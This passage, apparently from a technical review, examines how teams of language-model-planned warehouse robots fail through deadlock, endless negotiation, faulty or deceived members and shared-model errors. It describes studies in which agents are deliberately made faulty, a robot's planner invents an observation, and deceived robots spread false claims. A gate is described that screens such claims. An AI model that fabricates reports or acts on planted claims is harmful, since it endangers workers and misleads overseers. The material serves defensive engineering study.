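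The models contributed less in the large teams, where a simple rule chose the leaders and the model supplied only the waypoints. The conventional planner was only one of many possible alternatives, so the results do not show that foundation models are the best way to free stuck robots. The deadlock test also relies on the team's average speed, so it can miss a deadlock that involves only some of the robots. If R1 and R2 stand still in the aisle while the other four robots drive at 1.5 metres a second, the average speed is 1 metre a second and the system never calls the model.

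*FACA*, by Singh and Chandra (2025), uses language models before a standstill develops. When two simulated robots are about to come too close, their models exchange messages about whose mission is more urgent. Meanwhile, the controller rotates the usual repulsive force between them by 90 degrees, so they circle past each other as if on a roundabout. The less urgent robot makes the larger detour.

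Groups of four or eight robots passed through a narrow gap in about three seconds, with or without the language model, so the roundabout rule seems to have prevented deadlock. The dialogue determined who went first. In 100 simulations, the robots always arrived in order of priority with the model and never without it. However, they crossed a 100-metre-wide arena in those three seconds, and a real exchange of several messages could easily take longer.

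### Deadlocks written by a central planner

A central planner can prevent many of these conflicts, but it can also write a deadlock into its plan. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a list of actions for every agent in a single call. The lists can contain wait steps, such as "wait until agent 2 has finished step 3", which let agents work at different speeds and still act in the right order.

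Wait steps can also be circular. In the warehouse, the planner might have R3 wait until R4 is beside the pallet, and R4 wait until R3 is there. Each instruction makes sense alone and would pass a format check, but together they keep both robots waiting, and the pallet stays in front of the fire exit.

You et al. look for such circles with a graph of who waits for whom. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from R3 to R4 means R3 is waiting for R4. Before adding that arrow, the program follows the arrows that start at R4. If they lead back to R3, the new arrow would close a circle, so the program calls the planner for a new plan. An agent normally waits for only one other at a time, so the check takes at most one step per agent and can run continuously.

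They also trained the model to avoid deadlock. A plan that ended in deadlock lost a full point, more than for any other kind of failure. The trained model had the lowest deadlock rate, but the program still checked for circles.

Calling the planner too often can also cause failures, because new plans interrupt actions already under way. In a cooking game with two agents and no unexpected events, the trained model completed 96% of tasks when the system replanned only after a plan failed. When the system replanned at short fixed intervals, these interruptions cut success to between 18% and 29%. An untrained model dropped much less in the same test, from 92% to between 83% and 88%. Frequent replanning could lead a robot team into livelock if each new plan reversed the last one.

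### Central detection and local timeouts

A central graph identifies exactly which robots are waiting for one another, but it contains only the waits that the robots or their plans declare. If R1 and R2 both have the instruction "drive through the aisle", with no wait step, they can block each other physically while the graph has no arrows. The graph of You and colleagues also leaves out waits for something in the surroundings, such as a door that never opens.

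Reports can also arrive late. If R1 has backed out but its old arrow remains, the program may detect a deadlock that no longer exists. The program may also miss a real deadlock if the link to the dock fails.

Local detection needs no central program because each robot checks its own progress and acts if it has been stuck for too long. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a robot signals a deadlock if it and a neighbour are both slow and the neighbour is not getting closer to its goal, or if the robot itself has not reached a new waypoint for a set time. A conventional path planner then works out a passing order for the robots nearby, while the rest of the team carries on.

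The experiments used four, six or eight simulated robots with a learned controller and no language model. At a doorway, where the robots kept yielding to one another, all of them reached their goals in 16% to 48% of runs without the alarm and in 95% to 100% with it. In a five-metre corridor, the alarm raised the success rate from 0–9% to 100%. The paper reports 100 runs per setting, but percentages such as 15.63% cannot come from 100 runs, so some samples were probably smaller, though the difference is large enough that this hardly matters. The method needs a place where the robots can pass each other, and the planner searches only a small area around them, which may not contain such a place in the middle of a long aisle.

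A timeout alone detects a deadlock but does not resolve it. If R1 and R2 both back out after ten seconds, they may both return and meet again. Random waiting times make this less likely. Suppose each robot waits a random time between zero and ten seconds before backing out, and needs one second to notice that the other is reversing. Both then back out in 19% of attempts, so one attempt is usually enough.

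Priorities remove the remaining chance that both robots back out, because if R1 always gives way to R2, only R1 backs out. But a fixed priority can make the same robot wait repeatedly. A rule based on battery level avoids this only if the robots have each other's current levels. The robot with the lower priority must also be able to reverse. If R5 has followed R1 into the aisle, R5 has to back out first, whatever its priority.

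A central graph works best for instructions that wait on each other in a circle, which a program can find before any robot gets stuck. Local timeouts are better for physical blockages, and they still work when the network fails. Neither takes much computing power, so a team can use both.

### Conversations that never end

Planners that confer can keep talking without reaching a decision. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) creates this failure on purpose, to waste the computing budget of automated scammers. It sets up three agents that must all agree. One accepts only a mathematical derivation, another demands a working program, and the third looks for an unresolved assumption and rejects early agreement. No answer can satisfy all three, so they continue until an outside limit on rounds, time or cost stops them.

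Robots could be given instructions that accidentally prevent them from agreeing on which one should wait. If R1's planner is told never to delay a delivery and R2's is told never to let its battery run low, each may reject any plan in which its own robot waits. A limit on the number of rounds ends the discussion, but the robots then need another way to decide, such as a fixed priority.

Software can prevent some of these failures. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a language in which engineers specify who sends which message to whom, and which rules out deadlock. In one example, two models discuss a medical diagnosis until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. One of them decides after each round whether to continue, so neither can be left waiting for a message after the other has stopped. The guarantee covers only the exchange of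 messages, so the models may still finish without agreeing.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses a simpler rule. An agent waiting for an answer stops waiting when another agent sends it a question, so no circle of waiting agents can form. This works for software because an agent can abandon a wait instantly. A message can interrupt R1's planner in the same way, but R1 still has to drive out of the aisle.

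### When standing still is dangerous

A safety monitor that checks only distances does not detect a problem when R1 and R2 stand face to face in the aisle, even while R2's battery runs down. Suppose R2 has three minutes of power left, R1 needs 20 seconds to back out, and R2 then needs 40 seconds to reach the charger. That leaves the robots two minutes to settle who yields, enough for 12 rounds of discussion at ten seconds each. The chance that they fail to settle it in time is 0.02% with *q* = 0.5 and 9% with *q* = 0.9. If they fail, R2 stops in the aisle with an empty battery, and someone has to remove it before any robot at the dock can recharge.

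Which robot yields can matter as much as how soon it yields. In an example from Singh and Chandra, one robot is taking a patient to hospital and another is carrying equipment for emergency surgery there. The robot with the equipment gives way because the patient is closer to the hospital, 3.1 kilometres away compared with 5.8. Distance is a poor guide to which delay would do more harm, so engineers may prefer to set such priorities in advance.

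The team needs a deadline for the job, so that the system calls a person if the exit is not clear within a set time. A timeout on movement may not help if R3 and R4 wait for each other beside the pallet, because a robot told to wait is supposed to stand still.

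## False reports from faulty or deceived robots

Most remedies for deadlock depend on accurate reports, such as each robot's battery level.

Suppose a worker is kneeling in the aisle near the dock. R2 is the only robot with a view of that end, and it reports that the aisle is clear. This could happen in three ways:

- **Faulty sensor.** R2's object detector misses the worker, perhaps because the lens is dirty.
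- **Invented observation.** R2's planner never received a picture of the aisle. Another robot asked about it, and the language model wrote a plausible answer.
- **Deception.** Someone outside the team has led R2 to pass on a false claim.

The other robots receive the same sentence in all three cases. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that agents in this position cannot tell a reliable message from a faulty one.

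### How the report spreads

If the robots plan by dialogue, the report spreads from message to message:

1. R2 tells the team that the aisle is clear.
2. R1's planner reads this and replies that R1 will drive through the clear aisle.
3. R5's planner reads both messages and sends R5 in behind R1.

Strobel and colleagues propose putting messages from other robots into the same prompt as the robot's own sensor data. Unless the prompt separates the two, R1's planner may treat a message from R2 as something R1's own camera detected.

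Under a central planner, the report spreads in one step. The server writes "aisle: clear" into the shared state, and the planner sends R1 and R5 through the aisle in the same round. The robots receive only orders, so R1 cannot detect that its order depends on a single report from R2.

Either way, R1's safety filter should stop the robot in front of the worker if R1's own sensors work. But R5 is now behind R1, so R1 cannot back out.

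Both architectures could stop the false report earlier:

| Stage | Dialogue | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| R2 sends the report | A program on R2 checks that its camera has recently covered the aisle | The same |
| The report arrives | Each robot's planner judges it separately | One program checks it before it enters the shared state |
| The team plans | R1's planner asks who saw the aisle and when | The planner compares the report with other data or sends a second robot to look |
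| R1 moves | R1's sensors and safety filter | The same |

A central planner needs only one good check, whereas in a dialogue every planner that might act on the report needs its own.

### Agreement when some robots are faulty

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it can fail in any way, including by sending different messages to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors.

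For robots, the problem requires all working robots to accept the same version of a report. If the sender works properly, that version must be the one it sent.

Three robots cannot guarantee this if one may be faulty. Suppose R2 reports to R1 and R3, which then compare what they received:

- In one case, R2 works and tells both robots "clear". R3 is faulty and tells R1 that R2 said "blocked".
- In another case, R2 is faulty. It tells R1 "clear" and R3 "blocked", and R3 passes this on correctly.

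R1 receives the same messages in both cases. It must accept "clear" when R2 works, so it must also accept "clear" when R2 is faulty. By the same reasoning, R3 must accept "blocked" when R2 is faulty. R1 and R3 then act on different reports, although both work properly.

A fourth robot solves the problem. R2 reports to R1, R3 and R4. Each of these three passes the value it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it has. If R3 is faulty, R1 still has two correct values out of three. If R2 is faulty and sends different values, R1, R3 and R4 all end up with the same three values, so they reach the same result.

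In general, *n* robots can tolerate *f* arbitrary faults only if:

n ≥ 3f + 1

A team of six robots can therefore tolerate one faulty robot, but a team needs seven to tolerate two. When R2 sends a report to the other five robots, each of them relays it to the other four receivers, for a total of 25 messages. Ordinary software can relay the messages, so the language models do not have to write each one. Tolerating a second faulty robot would add another round of relaying.

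Lamport and colleagues show that their basic method cannot distinguish a failed link from a failed component, so a broken radio link counts toward the same fault limit as a faulty robot. If R4 is faulty and the link between R1 and R5 also fails, the guarantee for six robots no longer holds.

Signed messages remove the limit. If no robot can forge another's signature, R3 cannot change R2's report when passing it on. If R2 signs two contradictory reports, the others can detect this by comparing them. The working robots can then agree no matter how many others are faulty, as long as messages can travel between the working ones.

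### Why agreement does not make a report true

Suppose R2's detector misses the worker, and R2 tells all five teammates that the aisle is clear. The protocol works as designed, and the whole team accepts the same false report. A signature would prove that R2 sent the report, but not that the aisle was clear.

Lamport and colleagues discuss the same problem with faulty input devices. Their method ensures that all computers use the same input, but not that the input is correct, so they recommend several separate devices for important data, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

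Voting helps only if enough robots have made their own observations. To outvote *f* false observations, a team needs at least 2*f* + 1 observations in total, so outvoting one takes three robots. Their errors also have to be independent, which may not be the case if all three use the same model.

### Language models often fail to agree

The 3f + 1 rule shows when a suitable method exists, but language models that only discuss a question may not follow such a method. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was faulty or had a reason to prefer any number, but only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

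Adding one faulty agent to a group of eight sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result. In the warehouse, a faulty robot of this kind might delay the team more often than mislead it. Both models tested are small, and current leading models would probably do better.

Some teams avoid open discussion by having a leader propose an answer. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), each faulty leader can waste a round, so several in a row cause long delays. In the system the paper proposes, several agents answer at once and others score the answers. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. This limits the influence of faulty scorers as long as most scorers work properly.

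### Discarding extreme values

Discarding the *f* highest and *f* lowest reported values can also make agreement more reliable. Suppose the robots report the width of a gap as 88, 90, 91, 91, 93 and 250 centimetres. The plain average is 117. With *f* = 1, the filter drops 88 and 250, and the average of the rest is 91.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, put such a filter in front of 15 working agents that ran a small Llama model. The agents again had to agree on a number. In one set of ten-run tests, two faulty agents cut the success rate to 10% without the filter, but the rate was 100% with the filter. With four faulty agents, the success rate was 30% without the filter and 100% with it. The filter also worked when it discarded more values than necessary, so engineers do not need to know the exact number of faulty agents.

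However, the faulty agents had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. The filter would have let through a false value in the middle.

The filter can also remove a true report. If five robots report that the nearest obstacle is five metres away and R2 correctly reports a worker at one metre, R2's value is the lowest and the filter discards it. The filter cannot be used for a choice between "clear" and "blocked", because there are no extreme values to remove.

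*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* adapts the idea to messages in ordinary language. Each agent rates its confidence in the messages it receives, filters them and improves its answer over several rounds. The method is meant for tasks whose answers can be checked objectively. An agent can check a calculation by repeating it, but R1's planner cannot tell from a message whether the aisle is clear.

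### A swarm with faulty sensors

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a way to filter out false reports on 24 real robots that did not use language models. The robots drove over black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones, which was 25%. Up to nine robots always reported 0%. Real faults can have the same effect, such as wheels spinning in place on a black tile or a loose screw leaving the sensor at the wrong height.

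The robots kept copies of a shared record, a blockchain, which also ran the filtering program:

1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. Once the program has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those too far from the team's current estimate.
3. It averages the rest to get a new team estimate.
4. Robots with accepted estimates get their tokens back, plus a share of the tokens that the others lost. A robot with repeated rejections runs out of tokens and can no longer report.

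Even with nine of the 24 robots faulty, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, although the team took longer to settle on an estimate. The 3f + 1 rule would allow only seven faulty robots, but it applies when messages are unsigned and faulty robots may behave in the worst possible way. These robots signed their messages, and the faulty ones all made the same obvious error.

The method depends heavily on the first estimate, which is an unfiltered average. With nine faulty robots, this average is about 15.6%, which is 9.4 points from accurate reports of 25% and 15.6 points from false reports of 0%. The 2023 paper gives the filter's limit as 20 points, but a limit that wide would have let the false reports through. A later paper from the same group gives the limit as 10 points, which fits the results. By this arithmetic, a tenth faulty robot would have put typical accurate reports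 just outside the limit.

That later paper, *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* by Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), reports a case where the first estimate was badly wrong. In a simulated swarm of eight, half the robots were faulty at the start and pulled the estimate towards zero. The filter then rejected accurate reports from robots that joined later.

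Zakir and colleagues instead let the robots vote on which members to remove. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and the program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. New robots can vote only after supplying enough valid estimates. Requiring ten estimates worked better than requiring one, because faulty newcomers had less chance to vote out working robots.

The robots still removed some working members by mistake. The tiles lay in clusters, so robots in different places could correctly measure very different shares of white tiles. R2 has a similar problem in the warehouse. It is the only robot at that end of the aisle, so its reports may differ from the others' even when it is right.

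### Faulty agents in different team structures

The structure of a team can also affect how much damage one faulty member does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six systems of software agents, rather than robots, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to write code, solve maths problems, translate sentences and judge texts. One agent at a time made deliberate errors.

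| Structure | How the agents work together | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent receives work from agents that also confer | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents confer as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did best because the higher-level agent could compare several versions of the same work. A central planner can make that kind of comparison only if more than one robot reports on the aisle.

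The errors in the main comparison came from lower-level agents, so the result also does not show that a central planner is safe when it is faulty. In a separate test on two flat and linear systems, errors did more damage when they came from the agent that assigned the work. In one system, accuracy on coding tasks was 22.0% with a faulty manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer.

The study also tested telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector that corrected messages. Together, these remedies recovered 96.4% of the lost performance in one linear coding system. But although an inspector can find a bug by reading the code, it cannot tell from the sentence "the aisle is clear" that a worker is there. Even with code, the agents sometimes trusted a description over the evidence, accepting a faulty program after someone added a comment saying the bug had been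 corrected.

### Checking claims before robots use them

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, tested a defence for simulated robot teams. A program, which they call a gate, checks each message before another planner uses it. It looks at where the claim came from and whether there is evidence for it, such as an inspection record, and gives it one of four labels:

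- **Verified:** the gate has found supporting evidence.
- **Needs a local check:** a robot has to look for itself.
- **Contradictory:** the claim conflicts with other records.
- **Unverified:** the gate has found no evidence for the claim.

The gate passes verified messages unchanged. It also passes unverified messages, but adds a warning that the claim does not prove, for example, that an area is clear or that someone has approved a handover. The receiving planner still decides what to do.

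The gate cut the rate of violations, such as entering a closed area, from 70.0% to 36.6%. The remaining violations show that a warning alone is not enough. The test used one model, one task for each architecture and no real robots.

In the wider study, unsafe claims spread most under peer dialogue and least when a central planner mediated between the robots. However, the study tested the architectures on different tasks and did not include purely central control.

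The gate checks claims as well as senders, because a reliable robot can pass on a false claim with a genuine signature. Huang, Liu and colleagues recommend that each claim include its source, time, evidence and what it covers. R2's message might then read, "Dock end of the aisle clear, seen by R2's camera four seconds ago." This would at least show R1's planner that nobody had checked the other end.

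### What checking costs

Checking reports takes time and keeps robots from other work. Suppose R1 may not enter the aisle until a second robot has looked into it. If R3 is 12 metres from a good viewpoint, it needs eight seconds to drive there at 1.5 metres a second, plus about two seconds for a model call. Meanwhile, R3 cannot help move the pallet from the fire exit.

A shared record can add more delay. In the real swarm, additions to the blockchain were at least 15 seconds apart. A warehouse robot travels more than 22 metres in that time, so the record is too slow for deciding who may enter an aisle.

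In the tests, the gate marked only 92 of 610 messages as verified and attached a warning to the rest, about 85%. Those runs deliberately included false claims, so the share may differ in normal work. But if most messages still need checking, the team either spends much of its time checking them or acts on unverified claims.

General distrust hinders agreement even when every agent works. In tests by Berdoz and colleagues with no faulty agents, telling Qwen3-14B agents that some might be faulty cut valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%. Agreement also took about twice as long.

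Stricter rules also reject more true reports. Suppose each robot that looks into the aisle is wrong 5% of the time, whether the aisle is clear or blocked, and that the errors are independent:

| R1 enters if | Chance of entering a blocked aisle | Chance of waiting at a clear aisle |
|---|---|---|
| The one robot that looked reports "clear" | 5% | 5% |
| At least two of three report "clear" | 0.7% | 0.7% |
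| All three report "clear" | 0.01% | 14% |

Majority voting makes both errors less likely, but two mistaken robots can outvote a third that gives a correct warning. Where people may be in the aisle, it makes sense to require all three robots to report "clear", because a needless wait usually does less harm than driving towards someone.

But this rule lets one faulty robot close the aisle. If R2's detector keeps mistaking a shadow for a person, R1 cannot deliver its box and R2 cannot reach the charger. Ignoring R2 completely would reopen the aisle but also discard its next true warning. Until someone repairs the detector, the team can stop relying on R2's "clear" reports and have another robot check its "blocked" reports.

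## Shared models and shared services as common causes of failure

When three robots look into an aisle where a worker is kneeling, the chance that all of them miss him is tiny only if their errors are independent. If all three run the same model, whatever makes one robot overlook him may make the other two overlook him too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts of a system fail together for the same reason.

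A team without a central planner can therefore still have a single point of failure. Each warehouse robot might decide everything for itself, yet all six could share any of these:

| Shared by all six robots | How one fault reaches the whole team |
|---|---|
| Model | Every planner mistakes a kneeling worker for a box |
| Prompt | The instructions leave out the rule that only one robot may enter the aisle |
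| Map | A new shelf is missing, so every robot plans a route through it |
| Update | A new version misreads battery levels, and no robot goes to the charger in time |
| Model provider | The cloud service stops, and every planner stops with it |

### Three planners that vote

If three planners vote on whether the aisle is clear and each is wrong 5% of the time, independent errors give the majority the error rate mentioned earlier:

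3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose half of each planner's error rate comes from a cause that affects all three, such as dim light that their model handles badly. This cause is present in 2.5% of votes and makes every planner wrong. In the other 97.5%, each planner is wrong independently with probability *q*. To keep each planner's overall error rate at 5%, *q* must be 0.025/0.975, or about 2.6%. The majority is then wrong this often:

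0.025 + 0.975 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 2.7%

Adding planners hardly reduces this figure, because they all fail when the shared cause is present:

| Planners | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if half of the error rate has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.5% |

The shared cause weakens the stricter rule, which requires all three to report "clear", even more. The chance that this rule lets R1 into a blocked aisle rises from 0.01% to 2.5%, about 200 times as high.

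The calculation assumes only two possible answers, the same error rate for all planners, and a shared cause that always misleads all of them. It also treats their remaining errors as independent. The share of one half is just an illustration, and real planners may have more or less in common.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The argument is older than language models. In 1978, computer scientists proposed having several people write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

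Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random test cases.

The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

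About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. If so, planners from different companies could also fail in the same situation.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than predicted by the calculation that assumes independent failures, not that it is useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

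### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore have a larger proportion of their remaining errors in common.

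Agreement was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a group of models is worth:

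effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and φ was 0.39. The nine were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong about one time in eleven.

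Some of these items were also hard for people, whose majority answer counted as correct. The models were wrong on roughly a third of the items, so the correlation might differ for planners that are wrong only 5% of the time. If the correlation were the same, about 40% of each planner's error rate would have a shared cause in the voting example, and the majority of three would be wrong 2.3% of the time. The assumption of one half is therefore only a little pessimistic for models from different companies. Copies of one model with the same prompt and the same picture probably share more of their errors.

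Comparing models two at a time can also miss part of the risk, because the same correlation between pairs can produce different rates of majority error. Suppose three planners decide by majority vote, each is wrong in 5% of votes, and any two are wrong together in 2%. If all three always fail together in the same 2%, the majority is wrong in 2% of votes. If each pair fails together in a different 2%, the three never all fail at once, but the majority is wrong in 6% of votes.

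*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports such a gap in a test of 67 models. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Engineers should therefore count how often the whole team fails on the same case.

These tests all used text questions. They show that language models share many errors, but the rate of shared errors among robots in an aisle still needs to be measured.

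### Monoculture

The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists "monoculture collapse" as one of six main ways groups of agents fail. It describes copies of one base model as the normal arrangement, because a single model is easier to maintain and predict. But every copy can then make the same mistake in an unusual situation, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

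The analysis separates this from conformity, in which agents persuade one another of a wrong answer. R1, R3 and R5 could all misjudge the same scene without exchanging any messages, so stopping them from reading one another's answers before a vote would not help. Using different base models reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the models often have similar designs, training methods and training data.

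### Shared errors and shared outages

A shared error of judgement and a shared outage need different defences. During an outage, the robots receive no answer, so a time limit can reveal it. A shared error comes as a well-formed answer, and a second copy of the same model will probably confirm it. The error may also affect robots on different days, as each meets the situation that causes it.

Robotaxis can share a weakness of this sort. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo then paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). If cars run the same software, trouble with a few is a reason to stop the rest, so one weakness can take a whole fleet out of service even if most of the cars never encounter it.

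Engineers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of them true. In the warehouse, these could be "the aisle is clear" and "the aisle is blocked". If two models accept both claims, each must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for a tendency to answer "yes", this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. It missed cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent.

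A second provider does not always protect against outages. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were down at the same time, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to affected "compute partners". The companies have not confirmed a common cause, but the apology shows that one data centre can serve several companies.

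Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, they are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a data centre they share, that rises to more than four hours. A warehouse that pays for a backup provider should therefore find out where both providers run their models.

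Neither report mentions robots that stopped. The closest documented case in a robot fleet is the Baidu outage in Wuhan, described earlier, although its cause remains uncertain. FintecDaily cites a passenger who was told by customer service that the car had stopped because of a network fault. The cars may have lost contact with a cloud service, but a remark from customer service is weak evidence of this. Police counted at least 100 stopped cars, while Caixin Global (2026) puts Baidu's fleet in the city at more than 1,000. The fault may have affected only part of the service, or many of the cars may have been off the road.

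### Giving robots different models

Using different models seems the obvious defence against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests of 15 open models, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These figures come from simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

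Despite the lower correlation, mixing model families barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. With one type of classifier, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

The benefit could be larger for more accurate planners. If both are wrong 5% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the rate of joint errors from 2.0% to 1.5%. But if the second planner is wrong 8% of the time, the rate at ρ = 0.26 is 1.9%, which removes most of the benefit. It therefore makes little sense to choose a worse model just because it is different.

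Other results also support choosing models by both quality and error pattern. Chen found that a mixed group of models did better than repeated answers from one model when quality was equal. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams chosen for strong members that make different errors did better than teams chosen for quality alone. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates that a debating team of any size is worth at most 1.2 to 1.7 independent members if all its members use the same model, and at most 1.8 to 2.9 if they use models from three families.

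However, robots also have to work together, and teams that mix different models may be worse at that. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three agents. All six scored lower on coordination than the average for the same models in teams of identical copies, with a mean drop of 3.3 percentage points. Most did better on the basic tasks, so five of the six had nearly the same total score as the average for the identical teams. The study suggests that agents with different models may have to reconcile how they communicate and how far ahead they plan.

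*Consilience* (2026) found that moving the same four models to different positions in a group could also change the result considerably. Each agent knew only some of the facts, and the group pooled them. The best mixed groups were right 96.6% of the time, close to the 98.3% of the best group of identical models, but groups with several small models were right only 58.6% of the time.

For the warehouse, this suggests using one model for the robots that negotiate and a different, equally good model to check their decisions. The checker does not have to negotiate with R1 and R2 over who goes first, so using a different model there adds variety where coordination matters least. The system still needs a safe response when the checker disagrees with the robots. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compared the results of two separate programs and turned the signals red if they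 differed. Similarly, a robot at the entrance to the aisle can wait, but one halfway through cannot always wait safely.

### Different sensors, staged updates and an onboard fallback

A different sensor can help more than another model that reads the same picture. In the voting example, the shared cause makes all three planners wrongly report "clear" 2.5% of the time, and adding a fourth copy leaves that figure almost unchanged. If the warehouse instead adds a heat sensor that misses people 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, and lets R1 enter only when the sensor detects nobody, the chance of sending R1 towards a worker falls to about 0.13%.

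A backup sensor must not fail for the same reasons as the sensor it backs up. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected a component and both its backups. Three cameras on one shelf could likewise shake or lose power together.

Staged updates limit the damage from a faulty new model, prompt or map. If R5 runs the new version alone for a week, a serious fault affects one robot instead of six. The trial is likely to reveal frequent faults but can easily miss rare ones. One fault in the 1986 experiment caused 607 failures in a million tests, so a set of 200 random tests had only an 11% chance of revealing it. During the trial, R5 may also interpret messages differently from its teammates, which brings back the problem of mixed teams. If a cloud provider changes a model without warning, all six robots get the new version at once, so the warehouse needs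 a fixed model version or control over when it changes.

An onboard fallback, such as a smaller language model or a fixed rule, lets a robot keep working when its provider has an outage. But a smaller model trained on the main model's answers may repeat that model's mistakes, so it is a weak check on the main model's judgement even if it works well during an outage.

A fallback can itself become a common cause of failure if every robot follows the same rule, like the stop-in-place rule that iFeng describes in Wuhan. One passenger there was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

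## Hybrid control and runtime safety checks

A central planner can overlook a conflict, and robots that plan by dialogue may never settle one. Hybrid control is meant to avoid both problems by dividing authority. Engineers can also add checks below the planners to block unsafe commands, whichever planner chose them.

### A central plan that robots can reject

HMAS-2 is the hybrid that did best in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Its central planner revises the plan until each robot's planner accepts its own part. This catches some mistakes that a central planner would otherwise pass straight to the robots. In one recorded dialogue, the robots' planners reported to the central planner that its plan risked a collision.

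But each planner checks only its own robot's action. Suppose the central planner leaves the pallet out of its plan and gives R3 and R4 nothing to do. Only the planners of robots due to act join the discussion, so the planners for R3 and R4 cannot object. The other planners agree to the plan, and the fire exit stays blocked.

Feedback also gives a faulty robot a new way to cause harm. Huang and colleagues found that false feedback from one robot could make the central planner in HMAS-2 assign unsafe actions to others.

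As in a dialogue, the planners may never agree, so a real warehouse needs a limit on the number of rounds and a rule for what the robots do next:

- They can all hold their positions, which is dangerous if R2's battery is nearly empty.
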